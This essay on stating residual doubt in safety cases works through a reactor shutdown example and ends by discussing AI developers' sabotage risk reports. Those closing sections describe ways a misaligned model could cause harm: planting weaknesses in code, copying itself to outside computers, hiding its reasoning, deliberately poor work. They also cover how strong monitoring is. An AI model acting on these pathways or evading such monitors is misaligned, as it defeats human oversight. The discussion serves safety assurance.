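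## How can unresolved doubts be recorded in the argument itself?

The reactor's owner can write the 5 per cent doubt about the simulator into the safety case as a sentence, next to the step it could undermine, instead of folding it into a single figure. A reviewer can then see which claim the doubt affects and what anyone has done about it. Engineers have four main ways of doing this, which differ in what an author must show before accepting a doubt and in what happens to the top-level claim while the doubt is still open.

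### A separate argument about confidence

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, divides the safety case into two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The division is meant to prevent the rambling mixture of the two that Hawkins found in most safety cases.

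Assurance claim points, drawn as small black rectangles on the links of a GSN diagram, connect the two arguments. A rectangle can mark the link from a claim to the claims below it, to context such as a hazard list, or to evidence. For each rectangle, the author writes a short argument for trusting that link.

In the reactor case, one rectangle would mark the link between the test log and the claim it supports. The author has to argue separately that the log is trustworthy (for example, that it belongs to the right version of the software) and that it is appropriate evidence for this claim. Trustworthiness is usually easier to argue, so an author who had to make only one argument might choose that one. The doubt about the simulator concerns appropriateness. To argue for appropriateness, the author must support three claims: that there is good reason to think the simulated demands resemble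 real ones, that the author has identified the remaining assurance deficits, and that these deficits are acceptable.

The last of these claims takes the most work to support. For each deficit, the author argues either that evidence against the safety claim is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument would hold even if it did. For the untested slow rises in pressure, the author would consider how likely the missing trials would be to reveal a missed shutdown. This may be very unlikely if the software simply compares each reading with a fixed limit, but if it also looks at how fast the pressure is changing, slow rises are an obvious danger. This owner cannot use the second defence, because the claim about unforeseen causes rests entirely on the trials. The owner could use it if the plant had an independent trip that responded to temperature.

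If the author can't defend a deficit, the owner has much the same options as in the University of York's guidance. Hawkins and colleagues let an author stop when continuing would take effort out of proportion to the risk.

The method has two weaknesses. Its template requires only one of the two defences, so the owner could accept the doubt about the simulator because no plant has reported trouble with slow rises, even though the whole claim depends on the answer. The template also starts from the goal "Sufficient confidence exists" and then supports it, so the confidence argument, like the safety argument, is built to reach the conclusion its author wants, and confirmation bias can affect both. Hawkins and colleagues report that, in their preliminary experience, the method made safety arguments clearer and shorter, but they give no measurements, and their worked example is hypothetical.

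### Counting the doubts that are left

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) adopt the philosopher Francis Bacon's principle that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and then eliminate them. In this method, now called eliminative argumentation, people writing a safety case look for defeaters, which are ways the claim, the evidence or the step between them could fail, and then for evidence that removes each one.

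| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Reactor example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The software misses slow rises, which make up 1 in 50 real demands | Successful trials of slow rises |
| Undermining | The evidence | The log belongs to an earlier version of the software | Version records |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Simulated demands do not resemble real ones | A comparison of the simulator with plant records |

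The author then reports how many of the doubts have been removed. In Goodenough and colleagues' example, a program has four blocks of code, and each might contain an error that any run through the block would reveal. A single successful test runs through three of the blocks and removes three of the four doubts, so confidence is 3/4.

The doubt about the simulator could also be divided into four. Simulated demands might differ from real ones in speed, in starting conditions or in how often each type occurs, and the test computer might have a different processor from the one in the plant. If the engineers check plant records and equipment lists and remove every doubt except the one about speed, the count is 3/4. Another thousand simulated sudden rises would leave it at 3/4, because they would not remove the doubt about speed.

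Goodenough and colleagues warn against reading 3/4 as 75 per cent. A probability of zero means that something is impossible, whereas 0/4 means only that nobody has removed any of the four doubts yet, and the system may still be perfect. Nor can 2/4 be shortened to 1/2, because 2/4 leaves two doubts open and 1/2 leaves one.

The count also gives every doubt the same weight, and it depends on how the author divides the doubts into items. An author who had kept the doubt about the simulator as one item would have to report 0/1 after learning the same facts. An author who thought of a fifth way the simulator might differ would see the count fall from 3/4 to 3/5, although the system had not changed. If managers treat the count as a grade, they will discourage authors from looking for doubts, and the purpose of the method is to look for them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that authors could also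 raise the count by listing and removing many trivial variants of one doubt.

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Goodenough and colleagues say that an author who has removed every doubt on the list has "total (Baconian) confidence" in the claim. The 2012 report adds that the list covers only the doubts that someone has identified, and that it can always grow. But someone writing a summary can easily repeat "total confidence" and leave out that condition. It is safer to report the remaining doubt in words, such as "nobody has tested slow rises in pressure", and to use the count only to show how much of the list the engineers have worked through.

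### Defeaters and residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) responded to complaints that assurance is expensive and slows innovation by proposing to make it more rigorous. As in Rushby's earlier scheme, each step between claims should be deductive if possible. An author states any missing premise as a side-claim (also called a side-warrant) and supports it like any other claim.

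They also divide the use of evidence into two steps. The first goes from the evidence to a claim about something measured, and the second goes from that claim to one about something useful. In the reactor case, the measured claim is that the software ordered a shutdown in all 4,603 simulated demands. The useful claim is that it would do so on at least 999 of every 1,000 real demands. The second step needs the side-claim that simulated demands resemble real ones in every way that matters. If nobody has compared them, the diagram shows that side-claim with no evidence beneath it.

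Bloomfield and Rushby use a story from the Second World War to illustrate the danger of skipping the intermediate claim. To decide where to add armour to its aircraft, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in those that returned from combat. It found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the count included only aircraft that had survived. The engines had fewer holes because aircraft hit there had not come back, so the engines needed the armour.

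The next question is how strongly the evidence supports the useful claim. A claim may be very probable after the trials only because it was very probable before them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend also asking how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

For a simple version of the reactor case, suppose again that the system either never fails or fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands. Since the faulty system has only a 1 in 100 chance of producing a clean log, the ratio is 100, which is strong support. Now include the 5 per cent doubt about the simulator, and assume that an unrepresentative simulator would never trigger the fault. The faulty system then produces a clean log with a probability of

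0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

and the ratio falls to about 17. More trials of the same kind could never raise it above 20, because a faulty system always has at least a 5 per cent chance of passing. A faulty system that had passed the first set of trials would pass a second set 84 per cent of the time, so a second clean log would be weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who already knew the earlier results. They do not insist on numbers here, and see such calculations mainly as practice for informal judgement.

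Anyone who suspects a flaw can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. Until someone resolves it, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on that one, up to the top-level claim. An open defeater about the simulator would therefore leave the safety case without a valid conclusion. The engineers could refute the defeater with a separate argument, or change the system or the safety case to deal with it. They would keep a record of the exchange for later reviewers who have the same suspicion. They could also accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

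To decide whether a doubt is acceptable, assessors estimate its risk, which is the likelihood that the doubt is correct multiplied by the harm that would follow. They then place it in one of three classes. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, and the engineers must eliminate or reduce it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts could exceed it together, so someone has to track the total. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when added together.

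Suppose the owner sets the threshold at a 0.001 chance of failure on the next demand. With the 5 per cent doubt about the simulator, the two earlier estimates of that chance were 0.025 and 0.0012, depending on how well the owner expects the system to handle untested types of demand. Both exceed the threshold, so the doubt is significant. A comparison with plant records might cut the doubt to 1 per cent and the estimates to about 0.005 and 0.0004. The doubt would then be significant by the first estimate but minor by the second, so its class would depend on an opinion about demands that nobody has simulated.

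The classification matters because Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they judge whether an argument is sound. Once an assessor reclassifies an open defeater as a minor residual doubt, the top-level claim changes from unsupported to supported, although nobody has learned anything new. On the Nimrod, the project team made a similar change when it rated an unassessed fire hazard "Tolerable". Bloomfield and Rushby try to prevent this by requiring a conscious, recorded judgement about the risk. But they say that, for now, this judgement will be a best effort by experts, so the protection depends on how independent those experts are.

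### Arguing that the system is unsafe

The software company BlackBerry QNX has its engineers look for a counter-case, an argument that the system is not safe, when they prepare assurance cases. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company added eliminative argumentation to GSN and encouraged the engineer writing the case to record every doubt about the system's safety. This makes confirmation bias useful, since an engineer who sets out to show that the system is unsafe is more likely to find its faults.

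For the reactor, the engineer would try to support the claim that some real demands will not trigger a shutdown. The engineer might search plant records for kinds of pressure rise that the simulator never produced, and find several slow ones caused by a partly closed valve. They would then read the code for a reason the software might not respond to slow rises. Perhaps it treats gradual changes in a reading as sensor drift and corrects for them. This would turn the general doubt about the simulator into a specific prediction that the software will correct away a slow rise caused by a partly closed valve. An afternoon of trials could test that prediction.

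In GSN, the engineer could record this work as a challenge to the link between the test log and the claim. If the trials confirmed the prediction, the engineer would cross out the link to show readers of the diagram that the claim had lost its support. In Assurance 2.0, the engineer could instead attach what Bloomfield and Rushby call an exact defeater, whose claim is the direct opposite of the original. They recommend trying this when an author is struggling to support a claim, or when the argument for it has not persuaded reviewers.

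A failed counter-case is much weaker evidence than a successful one. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to show that the seals would fail, and managers treated their lack of proof as a reason to fly. A company could misuse counter-cases in the same way by giving one engineer a week to prove that a system was dangerous, then citing the engineer's failure as evidence of safety. This is partly why Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to argue that a system is safe rather than that it is "not unsafe". But they concede that an ordinary safety case often shows only that its authors know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, because nobody can be certain of having found every hazard.

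BlackBerry QNX's account is self-reported, and it does not show that engineers find more faults this way than they would with a good conventional review. Reviewers have also written counter-cases against a safety case by the AI developer Google DeepMind, so the method has now had some use outside traditional engineering.

### Can "no credible doubts" mislead?

Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to give "indefeasible" justification, meaning that its authors have examined objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. A manager might well shorten this to "no doubts remain", and a record of doubts should prevent such claims that the matter is closed.

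According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a safety case can be indefeasible and still contain residual doubts, provided that the people responsible for it know about those doubts, have examined them, and have consciously decided to accept them. It is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or known ones that nobody has dealt with. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow steps that fall short of deduction, so long as the argument is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

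This answers the objection for the full record, where a reader can find every accepted doubt. It is less convincing as a test of whether a safety case is good enough, because whether a doubt "could change the decision" depends on how willing the decision-maker is to change it. If a company has announced its launch date and will not move it, no doubt can change the decision, and the case passes however weak it is. The standard would be harder to abuse if the company had to write down, before assessing the doubts, which findings would stop the launch. Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this when they suggest that assessors state what evidence could disprove the case.

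Bloomfield and Rushby propose that assessors finish with a "sentencing statement", which begins with a judgement that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is too weak to decide. They say in their summary that the statement should cover residual doubts. But under their suggested headings, the assessor only confirms having explored doubts, so another heading is needed for listing those that remain.

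### Missing doubts and long lists

These methods can record only the doubts that someone has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby add up the remaining doubts to get an upper limit on the probability that the top-level claim is false, but the limit holds only if the list of doubts is complete. A list may be short because the system is good or because the search for doubts was careless.

For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search for defeaters as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the quality of the method and the care taken over it. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of argument step, so engineers can prepare standard objections to each kind and apply them every time. They would be unlikely to miss the doubt about the simulator, because they would ask the same question about every step from a measurement to a useful claim. They could much more easily miss the narrow pipe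 that two pressure sensors share, because standard objections find weaknesses in the form of an argument, and finding the pipe requires knowledge of the plant. The standard objection to a list of hazards is that it may be incomplete, and the usual reply is that competent engineers used an accepted method, which could be true even if none of them had looked at the pipe.

Researchers have started to use language models in this search, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) cites two such projects. But a program that proposes hundreds of objections could make reviewers more likely to overlook an important one. If engineers resolved 99 trivial doubts but not the one about the simulator, the eliminative count would be 99/100. Assurance 2.0 doesn't rank doubts automatically either. When an argument depends on all its claims, any open defeater leaves the top-level claim unsupported, whether it concerns a misspelled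 requirement or the whole basis of the trials.

Someone has to rank the doubts by their consequences. Hawkins and colleagues say that people writing large safety cases may not be able to write a confidence argument for every link, so they should start with the links that matter most for reducing risk and take care over what they leave out. They also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share the same deficit, since a shared deficit matters more than its position in any one branch suggests. The tool that Bloomfield and Rushby helped to develop can hide or show defeaters, which makes a large diagram readable, but open defeaters should be visible by default and resolved ones hidden.

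### When the system is a learned model

The reactor engineers can narrow their doubt about the simulator because they can read the software. If the code uses only the current pressure and its rate of change, they know which differences between simulated and real demands could matter. Engineers can rarely do this with a model that has learned its behaviour from data.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and assemble an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the failures in modern aviation have come from requirements that did not deal with the hazards, as when Boeing failed to allow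 for a single faulty sensor on the 737 MAX, and that no accident has come from a failure of verification.

Aviation has an excellent record in specification and verification, but both are difficult for learned models because nobody understands well how such a model works in a particular case. An author can still write the defeater "test inputs may not resemble real ones", but can't reduce it to a few specific differences and test each one, because the model may respond to a detail that no tester noticed. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't provide very high confidence, and that engineers must also understand how critical components work.

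The developer of a general-purpose model can't fully describe the environment or its hazards, because other companies build the model into products the developer may know nothing about. The reactor's owner can compare the simulator with the plant, but the model's developer has no single product to compare with its tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the companies building the products have to carry out the first five steps. Those companies can do this properly only if the developer also gives them its list of unresolved doubts.

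Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to rely less on the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they argue that engineers should aim for the safe use of AI rather than for safe AI. Engineers define a region in which the whole system is safe and add a guard, a simpler component that keeps the system inside it. In early 2025, they found no company or national AI safety framework that mentioned such designs. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

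Adding a guard lets the safety case leave many doubts about the model open, because the argument then depends mainly on the guard. This works well where a few measurements define the safe region, as temperature, pressure and flow do for a reactor core. It is much harder for a model that writes software or gives advice, because no agreed set of measurements separates safe output from harmful. The guard may then have to be another learned model, and its developer would face the same doubt about whether the test inputs resembled real ones.

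## How should the remaining uncertainty be worded for the people who decide?

The manager who approves the reactor's shutdown system will probably read a one-page summary and never open the diagram with its defeaters and residual doubts. The author must decide which doubts to include in the summary and how to phrase them. The philosophy of language helps explain how a true statement can mislead, and psychologists have tested how readers interpret phrases such as "very unlikely". Most of their subjects were members of the public reading about the climate, unemployment or disease, so the results apply to managers only by analogy.

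### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation normally assume the others are cooperating, so they read more into a remark than its words contain. He described cooperation with four maxims: quantity, quality, relation and manner. Kaas and Habli (2024) use these maxims in *Assuring AI safety* to judge how well someone communicates a safety claim. They regard a safety claim that a safety case supports as fallible knowledge, which a person can be justified in asserting even though it may turn out to be false.

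The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. "The software passed all its trials" is too little, because the manager doesn't learn that no trial included a slow rise in pressure. An appendix listing all 4,603 trials is too much, because the manager would have to notice that such a trial is missing.

Quality means not saying what you believe is false or what you lack adequate evidence for. An author may believe that "the shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands", but the claim lacks adequate evidence if the trials bypassed the sensors and control rods, because they then tested only the software.

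The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and Kaas and Habli think it may matter most. Suppose the manager asks whether a blocked pipe could disable the sensors, and the author replies that the software ordered a shutdown in every trial. The reply is true and well supported, but the simulator used in the trials had no pipes. A manager who assumes the author is trying to help will infer that the trials tested the sensors.

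Relevance also depends on the listener. Kaas and Habli imagine an AI system that predicts when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. One developer can tell another that the system is safe to deploy because its AUC-ROC, a statistical measure of accuracy, is 0.94. A clinician would also need to know what that number measures and how it relates to safe use.

Manner covers clarity, order and brevity. "The system responds promptly to credible pressure events" is brief but ambiguous. "Promptly" could mean half a second or two seconds, and the manager can't tell whether a slow rise counts as "credible".

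The statement "The shutdown system is safe" is clear and brief, but it misleads even if it is true, because the manager will assume that the author would have mentioned any serious doubt.

Kaas and Habli judge an exchange by how efficiently it persuades the listener to accept a claim that they assume to be true and justified. This is a weakness when a manager has to approve a system, because the manager is still trying to find out whether the claim is justified, and an author who aims to persuade can dismiss an awkward doubt as irrelevant. In one of their sample exchanges, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the ventilator system will be right. The clinician replies that there are always risks, that the machine only assists, and that its prediction will be correct. Kaas and Habli consider this sufficient, although the patient isn't told how often or when the system is wrong.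 For a launch decision, a better test of relevance is whether a doubt, if correct, would change what the manager ought to do.

Authors also leave doubts out because stating them alongside the claim sounds absurd. Vollet (2023) points out in *Fallibilism and the Certainty Norm of Assertion* that anyone who accepts fallible knowledge has to allow that "I know that p but it might be that not p" can be true, even though it sounds incoherent. "The system is safe, but it might not be" has the same problem. An author can avoid it by making a narrower claim and stating the doubt as a separate fact, as in "the software passed 4,603 trials, and none of them included a slow rise".

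### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability phrases fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, "very unlikely" one below 10 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" one below 1 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the phrases that way. At the University of Illinois, 223 volunteers, mostly students, read 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Sixty-five volunteers saw only the sentences, 67 could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and 91 saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

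The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33 per cent when the sentence gave no range, more than three times the highest value the IPCC intended, and 17 per cent when it gave one. One of the three sentences with this phrase contained a double negative, which could have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. Across the four main phrases, the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions fell from 53 to 41 per cent when the range was in the sentence. The separate table helped much less. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each phrase could mean, and these fitted the definitions completely in 6 per cent of cases without the table and 14 per cent with it.

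A later study collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers in every sample took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than intended, and that putting ranges beside the phrases reduced the error. According to Fordham University, most people took "very likely" to mean about 70 per cent. In a safety case, this error would make a rare failure seem more common than the author meant. That might make a manager more cautious, but two managers could also read the same page and act on very different estimates of the risk.

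Phrases of this kind have a further problem in safety work because the IPCC's scale does not distinguish among probabilities below 1 in 100. An author who followed it would have to call both a 1 in 1,000 failure and a 1 in 1,000,000 failure "exceptionally unlikely". For the reactor's next demand, the worst-case method gave a failure probability of 1 in 91, which is "very unlikely", while the uniform prior gave 1 in 4,605, which is "exceptionally unlikely". The manager would not know that the phrase depended on the statistical method.

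Organisations can improve their phrases by defining them the way people ordinarily use them. Budescu and his co-authors derived definitions from how Americans used the four phrases and tested them on British and Australian responses. About 40 per cent of the readings fitted, which is still a minority but more than the 26 per cent that fitted the IPCC's definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, also tested the approach with intelligence analysts of varying experience and again found that it worked better than the official guidelines. Their result is some of the best evidence from professional readers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed another team's experiment and supported its conclusion that intelligence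 organisations' current schemes fail to give writers and readers a shared meaning.

A reader can also understand a phrase and still make a poor decision with it. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) compared how experts and non-experts interpret verbal and numerical formats and which they prefer, rather than how well they make decisions with them.

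### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Authors may fear that a manager will stop trusting them if they report doubts. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some people read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". Other groups read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperature. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

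The researchers then combined the four online experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Adding a range ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") to the unemployment rate of 3.9% on the BBC website had no measurable effect on readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

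In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence reduced trust in the people who produced the number, by 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range had no significant effect on either kind of trust, even for forecasts of deaths. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid-19 study in which a range around predicted deaths did reduce trust in scientists. They also never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust.

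The vague sentence in these experiments gave no idea of the size of the uncertainty, while the numbers did, so the experiments don't show that numbers are better than words in general. A precise sentence, such as "nobody has tested slow rises in pressure", may have a different effect.

A fall in trust can also be appropriate, because a careful reader should rely less on an uncertain number. Ranges may reduce trust so little partly because readers don't take them in. In Kerr and colleagues' British study, people who saw a range thought the number no more uncertain than people who saw none did. In an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, participants found the figure about equally uncertain whether the width of the range was halved or doubled. The researchers suggest that people without further context could not tell whether a range was wide.

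### Five ways to state the doubt

The next table applies the common forms to the reactor. Its range runs from about 1 in 800 to about 1 in 40, the two estimates for the next demand that allowed for a 5 per cent doubt about the simulator. The estimates differed because they were based on different assumptions about how well the system was likely to handle demands that nobody had simulated.

| Form | Reactor example | What the manager learns | What the manager can't see |
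|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase alone | "Failure is very unlikely" | The author considers the risk low | How low |
| Phrase with a range | "Failure is very unlikely (1 in 800 to 1 in 40)" | The author's view and the size of the risk | Why the range is so wide |
| Range alone | "1 in 800 to 1 in 40" | The size of the risk | Why the range is so wide, and whether the author thinks the risk is high |
| Rating of the evidence | "Quality of evidence: moderate" | New evidence could change the estimate | Which evidence is weak, and whether the risk is likely to be higher or lower |
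| List of main doubts | "Nobody has tested slow rises" | What further work might help | How probable each doubt is, and any doubt that nobody has thought of |

A rating helps someone compare the evidence for twenty systems, but it won't help the reactor's manager choose between running more trials and checking the simulator against plant records. A list of doubts does help with that choice. A range and a short list of doubts therefore complement each other, particularly if the author says which doubt accounts for the width of the range.

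The manager also needs to know what the range means for the decision. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, notes that decision-makers may lack the specialist knowledge to interpret an analysis correctly, and stresses stating its "gist", or bottom-line meaning in context. If the owner's limit is 1 in 1,000 for the next demand, the gist is that the risk exceeds the limit whichever estimate is right. A manager given only the figures could easily miss this.

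The gist has to address the question that the decision-makers face. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) discuss a report by General McChrystal on sending more American troops to Afghanistan. The report did not explicitly address whether the extra troops would improve the chances of success by enough to justify the cost. Similarly, a manager cannot tell from "the new software makes a missed shutdown less likely" whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

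### Rewriting "the shutdown system is safe"

A fuller statement for the manager might read as follows:

> Version 12 of the shutdown software fails to order a shutdown in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sudden pressure rises at this plant. It ordered a shutdown in every one of 4,603 simulated rises, which supports the claim with 99 per cent confidence if those rises resemble real ones. We put the chance that they differ in a way that matters at 5 per cent, based on judgement rather than testing. Nobody has tested slow rises, and the trials did not include the sensors, their pipes or the control rods. This statement should be withdrawn if the software misses a shutdown at the plant, or if plant records show sudden rises unlike the simulated ones. It expires after twelve months, or sooner if the software or the pressure limit changes.

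The opening words limit the statement's scope, so the manager can't use it to approve the whole system. They have to ask for separate evidence about the sensors and control rods, and keep the plant out of states where slow rises occur until someone has tested them.

The claim now contains a failure rate, which the manager can compare with a limit. Kaas and Habli point out that before a system is called "safe enough", someone has already made a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable. A manager who is told only that the system is "safe" adopts that judgement without seeing it. The rate lets the manager work out the risk over the life of the plant and reject the limit if it seems too lenient.

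The statement gives the two confidence figures separately, so the manager can see that more trials would raise the 99 per cent but not change the 5 per cent.

If the statement lists the largest doubts, the manager can do more than say yes or no, such as pay for trials of slow rises or add a trip that responds to temperature. If an engineer thinks one of the doubts is a reason not to start the reactor, the statement should include that opinion. Thiokol's fax to NASA before the Challenger launch left out such an opinion.

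Agreeing in advance on the conditions for withdrawing the claim makes it harder to explain a bad result away afterwards, as the crew of Deepwater Horizon did with the "bladder effect". A failure in one further simulated rise would reduce the confidence from 99 to about 94 per cent, which would call for a correction and an investigation but would not by itself refute the claim. A missed shutdown on the plant's first real sudden rise would be strong evidence that the claim was wrong, because the chance of a miss would be less than 1 in 1,000 if the claim were true.

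If the statement of remaining doubts has an expiry date, someone has to look at the doubts again. NASA's last review of foam loss before Columbia's final flight relied on earlier reviews and an item that NASA had already closed. Renewal can become routine, but even then a named person has to claim that the statement still holds.

### Blame, false precision and inattention

One objection to a longer statement is that authors can use caveats to protect themselves. If the reactor fails, they can point to the sentence that mentioned uncertainty, and the manager takes the blame. Friedman and colleagues report that vague estimates of probability are common and deliberate in national security, and that official guidelines tell American intelligence analysts to use qualitative language. This shows that organisations choose vagueness, but not that they do so to avoid blame. The experiments on trust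 didn't examine authors' motives either.

Some caveats make it easier than others to avoid responsibility. The clinician's remark that there are always risks is true of every medical procedure, so nobody could show that it was wrong or act on it. The manager can check the statement "Nobody has tested slow rises" and do something about it. After reading it, the manager does share the responsibility, which seems fair if there is still time to order the trials.

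Another objection is that numbers look more precise than the evidence justifies. Budescu gives this as the reason most people avoid exact figures. Using a range partly answers the objection. In the 2009 experiment, Budescu and colleagues showed some readers the IPCC's own ranges and others narrower ranges made up for the experiment. Readers' interpretations of "very unlikely" spanned 20 percentage points with the IPCC's ranges and 12 with the narrower ones, so readers responded to a range's precision even when the range was invented. A manager is therefore likely to believe a narrow range for the reactor even if its author made it up. For this reason, the rewritten statement labels its 5 per cent as a judgement.

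Readers may also ignore both words and numbers, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Van der Bles and colleagues found that adding only the word "estimated" to a figure did not make people think it was more uncertain. Even with a range printed in the sentence, 41 per cent of readers' estimates in the IPCC experiment were outside the official definitions. Ranges in the sentence still helped somewhat more than a table that readers had to open. An author should therefore put the largest doubts next to the claim, because a manager is unlikely to look for them in an appendix.

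## How do AI developers state the risk that remains?

In October 2025, Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that one of its AI models might contribute to a catastrophe on its own initiative. It called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It kept almost the same phrase in later assessments until August 2026, when it raised the rating to "low". OpenAI's rule is to treat a model as having reached a dangerous level of ability if it cannot rule out that the model has.

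### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) deals with what the company calls sabotage risk. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer did not intend, and sabotage risk is the risk that such actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covers only Claude Opus 4 and leaves out harm that people cause deliberately with a model's help. It focuses mainly on use inside Anthropic and major governments, where a model was likely to have the most powerful tools.

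The argument rests on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then went through nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting weaknesses in the company's code or copying itself to an outside computer, and rated the protections against each as strong, moderate or weak.

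Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the skill for complex sabotage, but it was not highly confident that its tests had revealed everything the model could do. Of the pathways to harm, it was least able to rule out leaks of confidential information, because a leak takes little skill and a handful could do serious damage. However, a leak is also a long way from a catastrophe. Anthropic did not think it understood the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability.

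The company also listed findings that would put its conclusion in doubt, for example that a new model failed less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests, or that fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a model was doing in some setting. By these criteria, the conclusion also covered Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

This is close to the fuller statement about the reactor's shutdown system, since it has a defined scope, named doubts and conditions for withdrawing the claim. But it gives no figure for the risk, so nobody can compare the risk with a limit. No launch depended on it either, because Opus 4 was below the level of ability at which Anthropic's policy required such a case. The company wrote this one for practice.

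### The same phrase for a stronger model

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". By then, Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily for coding and research, sometimes with no person involved. The company relied less on the model's incompetence and more on evidence about its goals. It argued that current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, that an assessment had found no sign of any, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. Anthropic said that none of these claims was enough by itself, and that its case was weaker at ruling out goals that appear only in unusual situations.

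Some of the protections had become weaker since the pilot. Anthropic lowered its rating of monitoring from strong to moderate against a model copying itself elsewhere, and from moderate to weak against a model manipulating a government's decisions. In 2025 it had thought that a model doing deliberately poor work was unlikely to make an experiment take more than three times as long, but it now said four times. For five of the eight pathways in the new summary table, Anthropic either rated a protection lower than before or left out one it had previously listed. The list of pathways no longer included leaks, which Anthropic had been least able to rule out.

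The overall risk may not have grown, since better evidence about the model's goals could have made up for weaker protections. But the phrase has no stated upper or lower limit, so the risk could have doubled without any change in the wording. The evaluation nonprofit METR agreed with the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026).

The phrase also covers two different quantities. Anthropic applied it both to the risk its own systems add to that from other developers and to the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten companies posed equal and separate small risks, the total would be about ten times one company's risk.

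Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models, so readers at least know the direction of the change. Anthropic issued two corrections after three days. The first clarified that staff had attacked one key component of the monitoring system to test it, but had not tested the full system this way. The second limited some statements about risk to failures like those seen in Mythos Preview, where the original wording could have been read as covering all future alignment risks. Few readers could have spotted either problem without inside knowledge.

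### What "very low" means

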